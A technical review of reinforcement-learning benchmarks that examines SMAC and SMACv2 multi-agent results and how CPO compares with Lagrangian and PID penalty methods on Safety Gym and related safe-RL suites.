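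### StarCraft and the problem of teamwork

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), from 2019, uses small battles from the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier, sees only what is near that soldier, and cannot send messages to the others. The team fights the game's built-in AI and shares one reward for damage, kills and victory. Researchers report the percentage of battles won. Map names list the armies, so on 3s5z each side has three stalkers and five zealots.

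Treating the team as one agent is impractical, because ten soldiers with ten options each have ten billion joint actions. The soldiers also share one reward, so it is hard to tell which of them earned it. The specialised methods solve both problems by training with information that the soldiers will not have in the actual battle, such as the full state of the battlefield.

Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) learn a value Qᵢ for each soldier's action, based on what that soldier has seen, and assume that the team's value is the sum:

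> Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

QMIX replaces the sum with a network that uses the full state and whose output never falls when a soldier's Qᵢ rises. The soldiers can therefore maximise the team's value by each picking the action with the highest Qᵢ. COMA estimates a soldier's contribution by comparing the team's value with what it would have been had that soldier acted differently.

QMIX's restriction can make it fail at tasks that require coordination. Suppose two soldiers get a reward if both attack but a penalty if only one does. Whether the first soldier should attack then depends on whether the second does. QMIX cannot represent this dependence, so both soldiers may settle for staying back. Several later methods added components to fix this.

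The simplest alternative is to train each unit independently, treating its teammates as part of the environment. This has a weak theoretical basis because the environment changes as the teammates learn.

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) tested independent learning with PPO. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent estimates future reward from only its own observations, although all the agents share network weights. IPPO won 80% of battles on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three maps known for their difficulty, and significantly outperformed QMIX on each. PPO's clipping seems to explain this success. Without any clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps in the test, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. Clipping limits how fast each agent's policy changes, so it may also limit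 how fast the environment changes from the other agents' perspective.

That comparison also had a weak baseline. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted another team's result of 0% on the corridor map for multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which is IPPO with a value estimate that uses the full state during training. A few months later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reported 100% for MAPPO on the same map.

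Yu and colleagues explain how PPO could look so bad. In single-agent control, people usually split each batch of experience into 32 or 64 pieces and pass over it tens of times. On SMAC, splitting the batch into four pieces made MAPPO fail on every map they selected for that test, while leaving it whole was best on 22 of 23 maps. Even a careful researcher who used the standard single-agent settings would have concluded that PPO doesn't work for teams of agents.

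They also tuned QMIX, with a search of the same size as for their own methods. Over six seeds, MAPPO's median win rate matched or beat QMIX's on all 23 maps, and IPPO's did so on 21. RODE, a more elaborate method that assigns roles to the agents, learned faster on some maps. With equal training on MMM2, RODE won 90% of battles and MAPPO won 52%. But MAPPO was comparable or better on 10 of the 14 maps with RODE results, and it mostly caught up on the others with more training.

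### Winning battles with a clock

By 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents had to observe the battle to get those wins. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only their own identity and the current time step as input. Such an agent can learn "soldier 3 moves left at step 12", but it can't respond to an enemy.

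On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, open-loop MAPPO agents, which received no observations, did as well as those given full observations. On some larger maps, the open-loop agents did clearly worse but still won often. The only maps where both algorithms' open-loop versions failed were corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m.

A fixed list of moves can work in SMAC, as on the original Atari console, because each map starts every battle with the same soldiers in the same places and little in the battle is random. The open-loop agents had access to the full state during training, so their results show that such lists exist and can be learned with that information, but not that an agent could learn them without it.

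A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the team's value at each moment for trained QMIX agents, with every feature of the battle hidden. On all but one of the maps tested, the typical error was under 12% of the average value. By that measure, the agents' estimates of how a battle was going depended mostly on how long it had lasted.

Their new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the soldiers' types and starting positions for each battle. Sometimes the two armies face each other, and sometimes the enemy surrounds the team. Soldiers also have their sight and attack ranges from the real game, whereas the old version gave them all the same ranges. In an optional harder mode, only the first soldier to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, so teammates have to infer the enemy's position from that soldier's behaviour. The open-loop agents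 could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map.

### Full marks and free marks

SMAC had two faults that need different fixes. The first is saturation. When several methods win 97 to 100% of battles, the differences are too small to rank them. A harder version of the same task can fix this. The second is that some maps never required agents to observe the enemy or coordinate on what they saw, even when win rates were still low. Making such a map harder, for example by adding enemies, may only give agents a longer list of moves to memorise.

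A task can be saturated without being solvable by a policy that ignores its observations, and vice versa. MAPPO wins every battle on Corridor in its median run, so that task is saturated, but it did require agents to use their observations. Half-Cheetah still has plenty of room to separate methods, since SAC scores more than four times as high as the oscillators, but a policy can move the robot forward at a moderate speed without sensing anything. A high score on Half-Cheetah can show that an algorithm is good at maximising speed, but it is weak evidence that the robot can respond to its surroundings.

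Any results table can show that a benchmark is saturated. To check whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, researchers have to train a policy without that ability and see how well it does. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses this kind of check to select tasks. Its suite is for agents that can't see everything they need and must rely on memory, so it includes a task only if better access to the hidden information improves performance.

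The fault is still common. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained agents with no observations, not even a clock, on MABrax, a benchmark in which separate agents control the parts of one robot's body. These agents still earned a fair amount of reward on several of the robots. In a simpler game, four agents scored points by predicting each other's actions. Agents that had memory and saw their two neighbours' previous actions scored about 10. Blind agents still scored about 9, because agents that train together can settle on fixed, predictable habits. When scripted players replaced two of the four agents, scores fell to between 4 and 5 for every type of agent. Agents with memory did learn to predict the scripted players if they trained with them from the start, so the algorithm could learn the skill when the task required it.

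*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) audited 37 cooperative tasks by training IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory. Memory significantly improved the return on only 16 tasks. These included all 12 StarCraft-style maps, old and new, so those maps pass this particular test. The audit also found that one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's action on two-thirds of the original maps and two-thirds of the SMACv2 maps. The redesign may therefore have added less need for teamwork than its designers hoped, although the audit covered only three of the new maps.

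A negative result can also come from the limits of the algorithm. The audit found no significant benefit from memory in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what they hold from clues. A stronger algorithm might well make use of memory there.

### Do simple methods win only on easy tasks?

The locomotion results partly support the defence that simple methods match complex ones only on trivial tasks. SAC ran far faster than any simple method, and the oscillators could not cope with pushes. When Rajeswaran and colleagues made the walker start some episodes lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up but walked less efficiently than a neural network. However, the policy with random sine functions outperformed both, so the harder task required more than a linear policy but not deep learning.

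StarCraft gives a cleaner test, because the open-loop experiment identifies the maps on which agents really had to look. These are the median win rates that Yu and colleagues report for the four maps where blind agents failed:

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 98.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5% | 89.1% | 75.8% |

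IPPO ties with QMIX on one map here and beats it on three, whereas QMIX should have pulled ahead if the defence were right. The spread between seeds is large on two of the maps, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but nothing suggests that QMIX has an advantage in the harder battles.

The evidence for more complex methods is more mixed on SMACv2. With three seeds per method, Ellis and colleagues found that IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so seeing the full state during training helped little. QMIX learned faster than MAPPO and clearly beat it on two maps, but QPLEX, a more elaborate successor to QMIX, did worse than QMIX on several. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a method that divides credit among groups of agents of different sizes and significantly outperforms all its rivals on SMACv2. This is better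 evidence for added complexity than a lead on the original maps, because memorised moves can't explain it.

MAPPO's centralized critic also helped in Hanabi. With two players, IPPO scored 24.0 out of 25 and MAPPO scored 23.9. With five, IPPO fell to 20.8 while MAPPO scored 23.0, presumably because hidden information matters more in a larger group.

Difficulty also depends on the reward. The map 3m, three marines against three, is among the easiest in SMAC, and IPPO wins all its battles there in its median run. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), which used sparse rewards, IPPO won no battles on 3m. It won some on SMACv2, supposedly the harder benchmark, perhaps because random starts push agents to explore. IPPO's good results on SMAC thus depend partly on a reward given for damage throughout each battle.

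### How researchers use SMAC now

The original SMAC is still used despite the criticism. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a standard testbed and uses SMACv2 alongside it. Running both is sensible, and the difference between the results can be informative. The main results in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) are on the original maps, but its communication method won only 0.3% of battles on a SMACv2 map. The SMACv2 runs lasted 287,000 steps, compared with the 10 million that Ellis and colleagues used, so short training may explain much of the failure. The paper's own explanation is that the original maps are fixed, so the method sees the same armies repeatedly, and it acknowledges the SMACv2 result as a limitation.

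SMACv2 kept the old reward, which agents can increase without winning more battles. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method related to QMIX earned slightly more return than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as many battles. The paper argues that return is the better measure when return and win rate disagree, since the algorithms maximise return. That is a fair way to compare optimisers, but the reward was only a means of getting agents to win, and a team that does more damage without winning more often has not become better at the task.

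## Safety Gym, 2019: simple penalties against Constrained Policy Optimization

Safety Gym shuffles its layout every episode, so agents can't rely on a memorised plan. Ray and colleagues wanted a safety benchmark that required generalisation, because they thought agents could do well on Atari and the MuJoCo tasks with little or no ability to generalise. In 2019 they used it to compare Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed to respect a cost limit at every update, with versions of PPO and TRPO that added an adjustable penalty on cost. CPO failed to keep cost near the limit. The penalised agents succeeded, but they got much less done, and some may have met the limit by doing almost nothing.

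### Three robots and three tasks

The simplest robot, Point, has one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three motors each. Ray and colleagues designed it so that random actions would keep it upright and move it around a little, but it still has to learn to walk before it can do anything useful.

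Each robot has three tasks. In Goal it drives to a series of circles, in Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a series of targets. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained levels, the second much more crowded than the first, for a total of 18 environments. Nine more have nothing to avoid and are for debugging.

The things to avoid require different skills. A robot can drive through a hazard, but it knocks a vase aside, and a pillar stops it. In the Button tasks, it also has to dodge moving objects called gremlins and avoid pressing the wrong buttons. All of these count the same, so the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode applies to all of them combined.

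### How CPO and the penalties work

CPO keeps TRPO's bound on how far each update may move the policy and adds a second condition, on cost. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, another safety benchmark, write the update for a single cost as

> maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ and C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

Here πₖ is the current policy, π is the new one, and D measures how differently the two act. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more return action a leads to in state s than the current policy's usual choice there, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the average change per step into a change in total discounted cost, so the second condition requires the new policy's predicted cost to be within the limit.

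This problem is too hard to solve exactly when the policy is a neural network. CPO therefore approximates the return and the cost as linear functions near the current policy, and the distance as a quadratic function.

Suppose a policy has two weights, and one update may change them by x and y as long as x² + y² ≤ 1. Each unit of x or y adds 1 to the return, but each unit of x also adds 10 to the cost, which is now 22 and has a limit of 25. TRPO would ignore the cost and increase both weights by 0.71, raising the cost to about 29. CPO increases the first weight by only 0.3, which brings the predicted cost to the limit, and the second by 0.95. The return then rises by 1.25 instead of 1.41.

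A Lagrangian method would take the step that maximises return minus λ times cost. At λ = 0.05, that step has x = 0.45 and the cost reaches 26.5. This is over the limit, so λ goes up before the next update. With λ at about 0.069, the method would have taken the same step as CPO. In effect, CPO calculates the right penalty from scratch at every update, while a Lagrangian method finds it by trial and error and carries it over between updates.

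CPO looks better in theory because it bounds how far an update can exceed the limit in the worst case, while TRPO-Lagrangian has no such guarantee. But CPO's calculation depends on accurate estimates. If each unit of x really added 20 to the cost, the same step would take the cost to 28. A Lagrangian method also makes errors of this kind, but its λ keeps rising as long as the measured cost stays too high, whatever the reason. That difference may explain much of what happened in Safety Gym.

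### The scores

Ray and colleagues scaled each result so that unconstrained PPO scored 1. For violations, they took the cost above 25 and divided it by PPO's cost above 25, and any policy under the limit scored 0. If PPO had a cost of 65 and another method had 45, for example, the other method's violation would be 20/40, or 0.5. These are the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, with the cost rate covering the whole of training:

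| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO had more than twice the return of either penalty method, but it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the penalty methods removed over 97%. The benchmark ranks all policies that violate the cost limit below all those that meet it, so CPO ranks below both penalty methods. Neither penalty method ranks above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

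Ray and colleagues justify having a limit by arguing that a safety requirement usually has a level below which further reductions in cost don't make the system meaningfully safer. This is also the argument for such a strict rule, but nothing in the tasks makes 25 that level, and a robot with a cost of 26 is hardly more dangerous than one with 24.

A softer rule would score each method by its return minus w times its violation. At w = 1, PPO's excess cost would exactly cancel its return. With the averages above, plain TRPO, which has no safety method, comes out best if w is below about 0.58, and TRPO-Lagrangian comes out best if w is above about 0.79. CPO comes out best only between those values. So the choice of rule does determine how CPO compares with the penalties, but the softer rule would not help CPO much. Most people who would accept CPO's level of violation would do better with plain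 TRPO, and most others would do better with the penalty.

### The robot that got nowhere

The averages hide large differences between the robots. Each cell gives the return and then the violation:

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 1.005 / 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.794 / 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 / 0.021 | 0.054 / 0.019 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

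On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian almost met the limit but earned no return. The averages can't show whether the robot stood still or moved around without making progress. CPO earned about half the return of unconstrained PPO and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

Ray and colleagues did not include a do-nothing policy in their comparison. A robot that never moved would score about 0 on all three measures, apart from occasional collisions with gremlins, the benchmark's moving obstacles. It would therefore rank above CPO overall, and above PPO-Lagrangian on Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian also had a return of 0.0 but had a cost rate of 0.218. The simplest way to fix this flaw in the ranking is to require a minimum return as well as a maximum cost.

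Plain PPO learned to walk Doggo to its goals, and agents trained with penalties met the limit on several of the Point tasks while still earning a fair return. But the penalized agents did not learn to walk Doggo and stay within the limit at the same time. One plausible explanation is that a robot that can't yet steer runs into things as soon as it moves, so the penalty rises before walking starts to earn reward. Ray and colleagues concluded that safe walking would need new algorithms.

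### How far to trust the 2019 result

The comparison used three seeds per environment, which is very few for any single task. But across 18 environments that gives 54 runs per method, and CPO's violations were far larger than those of the penalty methods for every robot and at both levels of difficulty. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though it could easily explain the small differences between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

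Tuning is a bigger worry, because Ray and colleagues set the hyperparameters by hand until each class of algorithm performed reasonably, and they warned that the results might not be the best each could do. They also ran CPO without one of its original parts, a learned failure predictor that had adjusted the cost in the earlier experiments. The penalty methods had no predictor either, so the comparison of update rules was fair, but it didn't test CPO as its inventors had used it, and the predictor might well have helped.

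Researchers' usual bias toward their own methods should have favoured CPO, because Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the Safety Gym paper and the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. He also knew the algorithm well. He and his colleagues called its poor performance surprising and said that the reliability of the Lagrangian methods contradicted the 2017 result. They attributed CPO's results to approximation errors that kept it from meeting the limit, and to Safety Gym being harder than the tasks on which it had been tested before.

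### The same trade-off with other robots

The result mostly held in GUARD, a benchmark built by Zhao and colleagues, which suggests that it was not peculiar to Safety Gym or to OpenAI's tuning. Every method in GUARD had the same TRPO core and the same small networks, so only the safety parts differed. The robots included a humanoid, a drone and two robot arms, and some tasks had "ghosts", hazards that slowly move towards the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a lower cost than CPO in 39 of the 45 published comparisons. CPO had the lower cost in the other six, four of which involved the drone, and the higher return in 43 of the 45.

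Each comparison used two seeds, so no single result is strong evidence, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. It closely matches the Safety Gym results, including the low returns of the penalty methods on complicated robots. When the four-legged Ant had to chase moving targets, for instance, it scored 1.35 with plain TRPO, 1.41 with CPO and −0.36 with TRPO-Lagrangian.

GUARD also shows that the cost limit can change which methods count as safe. Zhao and colleagues set it to zero, and almost no method reached zero on any task, so nearly everything would have failed under the Safety Gym rule. But CPO's cost never went above 23, so with a limit of 25 it would have passed all 45 tests and beaten TRPO-Lagrangian on return in 43. Plain TRPO would also have passed 35 of the tests, so these results are weak evidence for CPO. A limit can therefore be so strict or so loose that it no longer separates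 safe methods from unsafe ones.

One of GUARD's methods uses a second network to set a different penalty weight λ for each situation, instead of one λ everywhere. Zhao and colleagues found that it generally achieved higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian, but usually with slightly higher cost.

### Whose CPO?

The software for Safety Gym aged quickly, because it relied on a link to the physics simulator that nobody maintained after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite and added robots, tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. They also checked their versions of the algorithms against other people's. For each one they divided the average return over ten tasks by the average cost, so that a higher number is better:

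| Method | Ji and colleagues' code | OpenAI's code | A third library |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.41 | – |

CPO's score varies more than threefold depending on who wrote the code. With OpenAI's version it loses clearly to both penalty methods, as it did in 2019, but with the new version it beats TRPO-Lagrangian. The 2019 result may therefore partly reflect OpenAI's implementation of CPO. An algorithm with more steps has more places for a subtle mistake, which is itself a practical argument for the simple method. The scores in the table call for some caution, because the best ones come from the code that Ji and colleagues wrote and knew best, and because a ratio of return to cost ignores the cost limit and gives extra credit to policies that stay far below it.

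The central finding still holds with the new code. Four of the ten tasks were navigation tasks like Safety Gym's, and CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four with every implementation. The new code reduced its average cost on those tasks from 2.8 to 1.5 times the limit.

Ji and colleagues then ran their own versions on 26 tasks. Twenty were navigation tasks, and in the other six a robot earns reward for running but must not go too fast. Their published scores give the following picture, in which a task within the limit counts as zero excess:

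| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19 of 26 | 18% |
| CPO | 14 of 26 | 44% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 of 26 | 32% |

PPO-Lagrangian is the safest on both measures. TRPO-Lagrangian broke the limit more often than CPO, but several times by less than a tenth, so the order of these two depends on the measure. A strict pass-or-fail rule would favour CPO here, but it counted against CPO in 2019.

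### Where CPO earned its complexity

CPO was better on some of these tasks. When Doggo had to reach goals, CPO achieved 0.30 of PPO's return at half the permitted cost, while PPO-Lagrangian achieved 0.05 at no cost. When Doggo had to push a box, CPO achieved 0.46 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.09, both with no measurable cost. CPO's advantage was clearest when a small racing car had to push the box. It achieved 0.94 of PPO's return at 13% of the permitted cost, while PPO-Lagrangian had no cost but a return of −0.40, which is worse than if the car had stayed still.

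So the weakness seen with Doggo in 2019 comes from the way people usually run the penalty, and a method that handles the constraint differently can sometimes avoid it. TRPO-Lagrangian also avoided it in Doggo's pushing task, with a return of 0.53 within the limit, which suggests that the underlying algorithm matters too.

No method solved the Button tasks. Ji and colleagues ran eight safety methods on five robots, and no policy that stayed within the cost limit earned more than a tenth of PPO's return, whether the robot had legs or wheels. Several policies would count as successes if judged by cost alone.

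CPO also had a steadier cost during training. Both methods' costs swung above and below the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian's spent more time far from it in either direction. A robot far above the limit is dangerous, and one far below it is probably more cautious than it needs to be. Ji and colleagues found that adding a controller to the multiplier reduced these swings, which suggests that the problem is how the penalty adjusts rather than the use of a penalty.

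The penalty also did better with several agents. Ji and colleagues split control of simulated bodies between agents, so that one might control the front legs and another the back, and limited the speed of the whole body. They compared MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to the MAPPO algorithm from the StarCraft experiments, with MACPO, a multi-agent version of CPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all seven tasks with published scores, while MACPO exceeded it on four. MAPPO-Lagrangian also matched or beat MACPO's return on five of the seven. MACPO had the higher return on both versions of Half-Cheetah, and on one of them it also stayed within the limit.

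MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was close to zero on six of the tasks, far below the limit, so it may have been able to run faster and still stay within the limit.

### Power grids and warehouses

All of these tests involve robots moving around. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison to industrial planning, with tasks such as running power stations, scheduling maintenance and managing stock. Examples of breaking a constraint include overloading a line and failing to meet demand. The comparison included CPO, several penalty methods, and FOCOPS, which solves a constrained problem similar to CPO's but uses simpler approximations and less computation.

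Some results appear to reverse the earlier finding. In a task about where to build generators and power lines, CPO and FOCOPS had no violations, while DDPG-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to DDPG, ended with a cost of 689,140, and SAC-Lagrangian, which adds one to SAC, ended with 600. In a task about scheduling power stations, CPO had a cost of 5.6 and FOCOPS had none, compared with 108 for DDPG-Lagrangian and 153 for SAC-Lagrangian.

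But TRPO-Lagrangian also uses a penalty, and it had the best overall balance of reward and violations in the study, with no violations on the generator task and a cost of 9.2 on the power stations. The methods that did badly, DDPG and SAC, learn from a store of past experience, much of it from older versions of the policy, whereas TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS use only fresh experience. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the stored data give a misleading estimate of the current policy's cost, which would make the penalty settle at the wrong level. If they are right, the poor results reflect how cost was estimated and are only weak evidence against penalties themselves.

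FOCOPS arguably has one real win, on the power stations, where it came within 1% of TRPO-Lagrangian's reward with no violations. But on maintenance scheduling its cost was 616, compared with 20 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 30 for CPO.

Every method failed on the hardest tasks. In one, the agent blends raw materials into products that must meet quality standards, and the best possible reward is 1,800. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both earned almost no reward and still had a cost of 190. This is worse than the result for Doggo, where the cost was at least low.

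In planning problems like these, unlike in robot tasks, a conventional optimiser can often calculate the best possible reward, so a reader can see how good a score is as well as which method scored highest. For the warehouse task, the best possible reward is 11,266. The best of the eight learning methods reached 7,599, about two-thirds of that, while CPO reached 7,303 and TRPO-Lagrangian 7,198, all without violations. If compared only with each other, these three would look like good methods with similar scores.

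Ramanujam and colleagues also tried a stock-control rule with no learning, which orders a fixed amount when stock on hand plus stock on order falls to a set level. It earned 10,949, which is 44% more than the best learning method and within 3% of the optimum. A similar rule that tops stock up to a target level earned 7,610, about the same as the best learning method. The published figures give rewards but not costs for the two rules, so they don't show whether either rule kept to the limits on orders and stock.

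## Refinements of the penalty: controllers, fixed weights and the choice of cost limit

In the 2019 comparison, the plain adjustable penalty held the average cost near the limit, but the cost can still swing widely during training. Researchers have since proposed more elaborate rules for adjusting the penalty, and one group has argued for returning to a fixed penalty. Showing that any of these beats the plain rule has been hard, partly because the ranking of the methods can change with the cost limit.

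### The plain rule and the PID rule

As a formula, the plain rule for updating the multiplier λ is

> λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the latest batch's average cost, d the limit and η the step size. With λ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a batch with an average cost of 45 raises λ to 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.7.

This rule reacts late because λ is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The penalty is then too large, and the cost drops well below the limit before λ comes down.

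Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated this as a problem in control engineering. Engineers would call the plain rule an integral controller, since it responds only to accumulated error. They often add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, and call the combination PID control. The PID rule for the multiplier is

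> Δ = C − d
>
> I ← max(0, I + Δ)
>
> λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev))

where C_prev is the cost of the previous batch and K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the three terms. The derivative term acts only when the cost is rising. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the plain rule with η = K_I.

Suppose K_P = 0.02, K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0.01 and I = 50, so that the integral term alone gives the same λ of 0.5 as before. If the cost then rises from 35 to 45, Δ is 20 and I becomes 70, so λ = 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.2. The table continues the example for two more batches:

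| Cost of the batch | λ under the plain rule | λ under the PID rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The PID penalty is larger than the plain rule's while the cost is high, and it falls sooner. By the third batch, the cost is well under the limit, but the plain rule's penalty is still above its starting value.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks. On each task they tried a wide range of step sizes K_I, with the plain rule and with a proportional term at two strengths, and averaged four runs per setting. They measured safety during training by adding up how far the cost exceeded the limit at each update. Except at the largest step sizes, the proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks. On a crowded course for the four-legged Doggo, it also gave combinations of high return and low violation that the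 plain rule did not reach at any step size. A large enough step size removed the swings under the plain rule too, but λ then jumped between extremes and the return was lower.

The comparison was fair to the plain rule, which was tested over the same range of step sizes. Four runs are few, but the improvement appears across many settings, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The paper's other claim, a new state of the art on Safety Gym, is less secure because the test on that Doggo course used a cost limit of 50 and a network with memory, whereas the 2019 benchmark used a limit of 25 and networks without memory.

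Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tried the PID rule in *Sauté RL* while testing their own method, which aims to keep every episode within the limit, instead of just the average. Their method gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an extra input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. They combined the PID rule with TRPO and found no significant difference from TRPO-Lagrangian "even after significant tuning efforts", although they thought PID made training somewhat more stable.

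This tie is weaker evidence than it seems. In Sootla and colleagues' navigation task for the Point robot, the limit was 20 and TRPO without a penalty already had an average cost of 16.2. Neither rule needed to reduce the cost much, so they were likely to tie. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, the limit was 10 and TRPO without a penalty had a cost of 18.2, so the penalty did need to reduce it. The PID rule brought the average cost down to 5.7 and the plain rule to 6.4, with almost the same task score. The 99th percentile of cost was 10.9 for PID and 14.9 for the plain rule, which looks like a modest advantage for PID, but Sootla and colleagues report that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on Reacher. Their experiments therefore give little reason to think that PID produces a better final policy, though they could easily have missed a small improvement.

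Their own method had an average cost of only 0.2 on the Point task, and its task score of 2.77 was close to TRPO-Lagrangian's 2.96. They tuned their method on the Safety Gym tasks but left TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO at their default settings, and did the reverse on Reacher. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in cost, particularly since TRPO-Lagrangian was only trying to keep its average cost under 20. Their method was solving a stricter problem, and the extra input is a sensible way to solve it.

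### One task, two limits, two winners

The most thorough comparison of the two rules is by Spoor and colleagues, published in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In four, the Point robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The other four are running tasks with a speed limit, for Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Ant.

They first trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks. Plotting average return against average cost for these multipliers gives an estimate of each task's Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which return cannot be raised without also raising cost. They then ran the plain rule, the PID rule and the best fixed multiplier at each of two cost limits. They used ten seeds per configuration, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, or about 57,000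 CPU-core hours.

The slope of the frontier shows how much return a stricter cost limit would sacrifice. On the circling task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that, so lowering the limit from 150 to 100 would sacrifice little return, while lowering it from 20 to 10 would sacrifice a lot. On the button task, the slope is roughly constant. Hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Because the frontiers have different shapes, a limit of 25 tests agents differently on each task.

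These are the results for three of the tasks, with return first and cost second:

| Task | Limit | Best fixed multiplier | Plain rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| Point, goals | 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| Point, box | 10 | 0.88 / 11.88 | 0.59 / 8.88 | 1.98 / 10.68 |
| Point, box | 25 | 4.96 / 28.05 | 4.38 / 25.35 | 5.49 / 20.36 |
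| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.31 | 1,683 / 24.54 | 1,444 / 26.56 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.91 | 1,683 / 357.75 | 1,713 / 347.49 |

Spoor and colleagues define the winner as the method with the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. By this criterion, the plain rule wins seven of the 16 comparisons, PID wins six and the fixed multiplier wins two. In the remaining comparison, the goal task at a limit of 25, every method exceeds the limit. The winner also depends on the limit. At a limit of 10, the plain rule meets the limit on all four navigation tasks and PID on one. At a limit of 25, PID meets it on three and the plain rule on one. A paper that tested only one of these limits could therefore have recommended either method, depending on which limit it used.

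Some of these wins and losses are probably luck. In the box task at a limit of 25, for instance, the plain rule's cost of 25.35 counts as a failure, but its standard error is about 0.75, so its true average may well be below 25. All four of the plain rule's failures were less than 12% over the limit. PID's failure on the goal task at a limit of 10 is much too large to be noise, since its cost was almost three times the limit.

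That failure may have more to do with the PID settings than with PID itself. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, which they acknowledge as a limitation. With such a small K_I, the penalty grows slowly. Each run had 1,750 batches of 20,000 steps. If λ changes once per batch and the cost stays 17 over the limit throughout, the integral term reaches only 17 × 1,750 × 0.0001, or about 3. The best fixed multiplier for that task and limit was 4.67, so training may have ended before PID's penalty was large enough. Nobody varied the plain rule's step size of 0.035 either.

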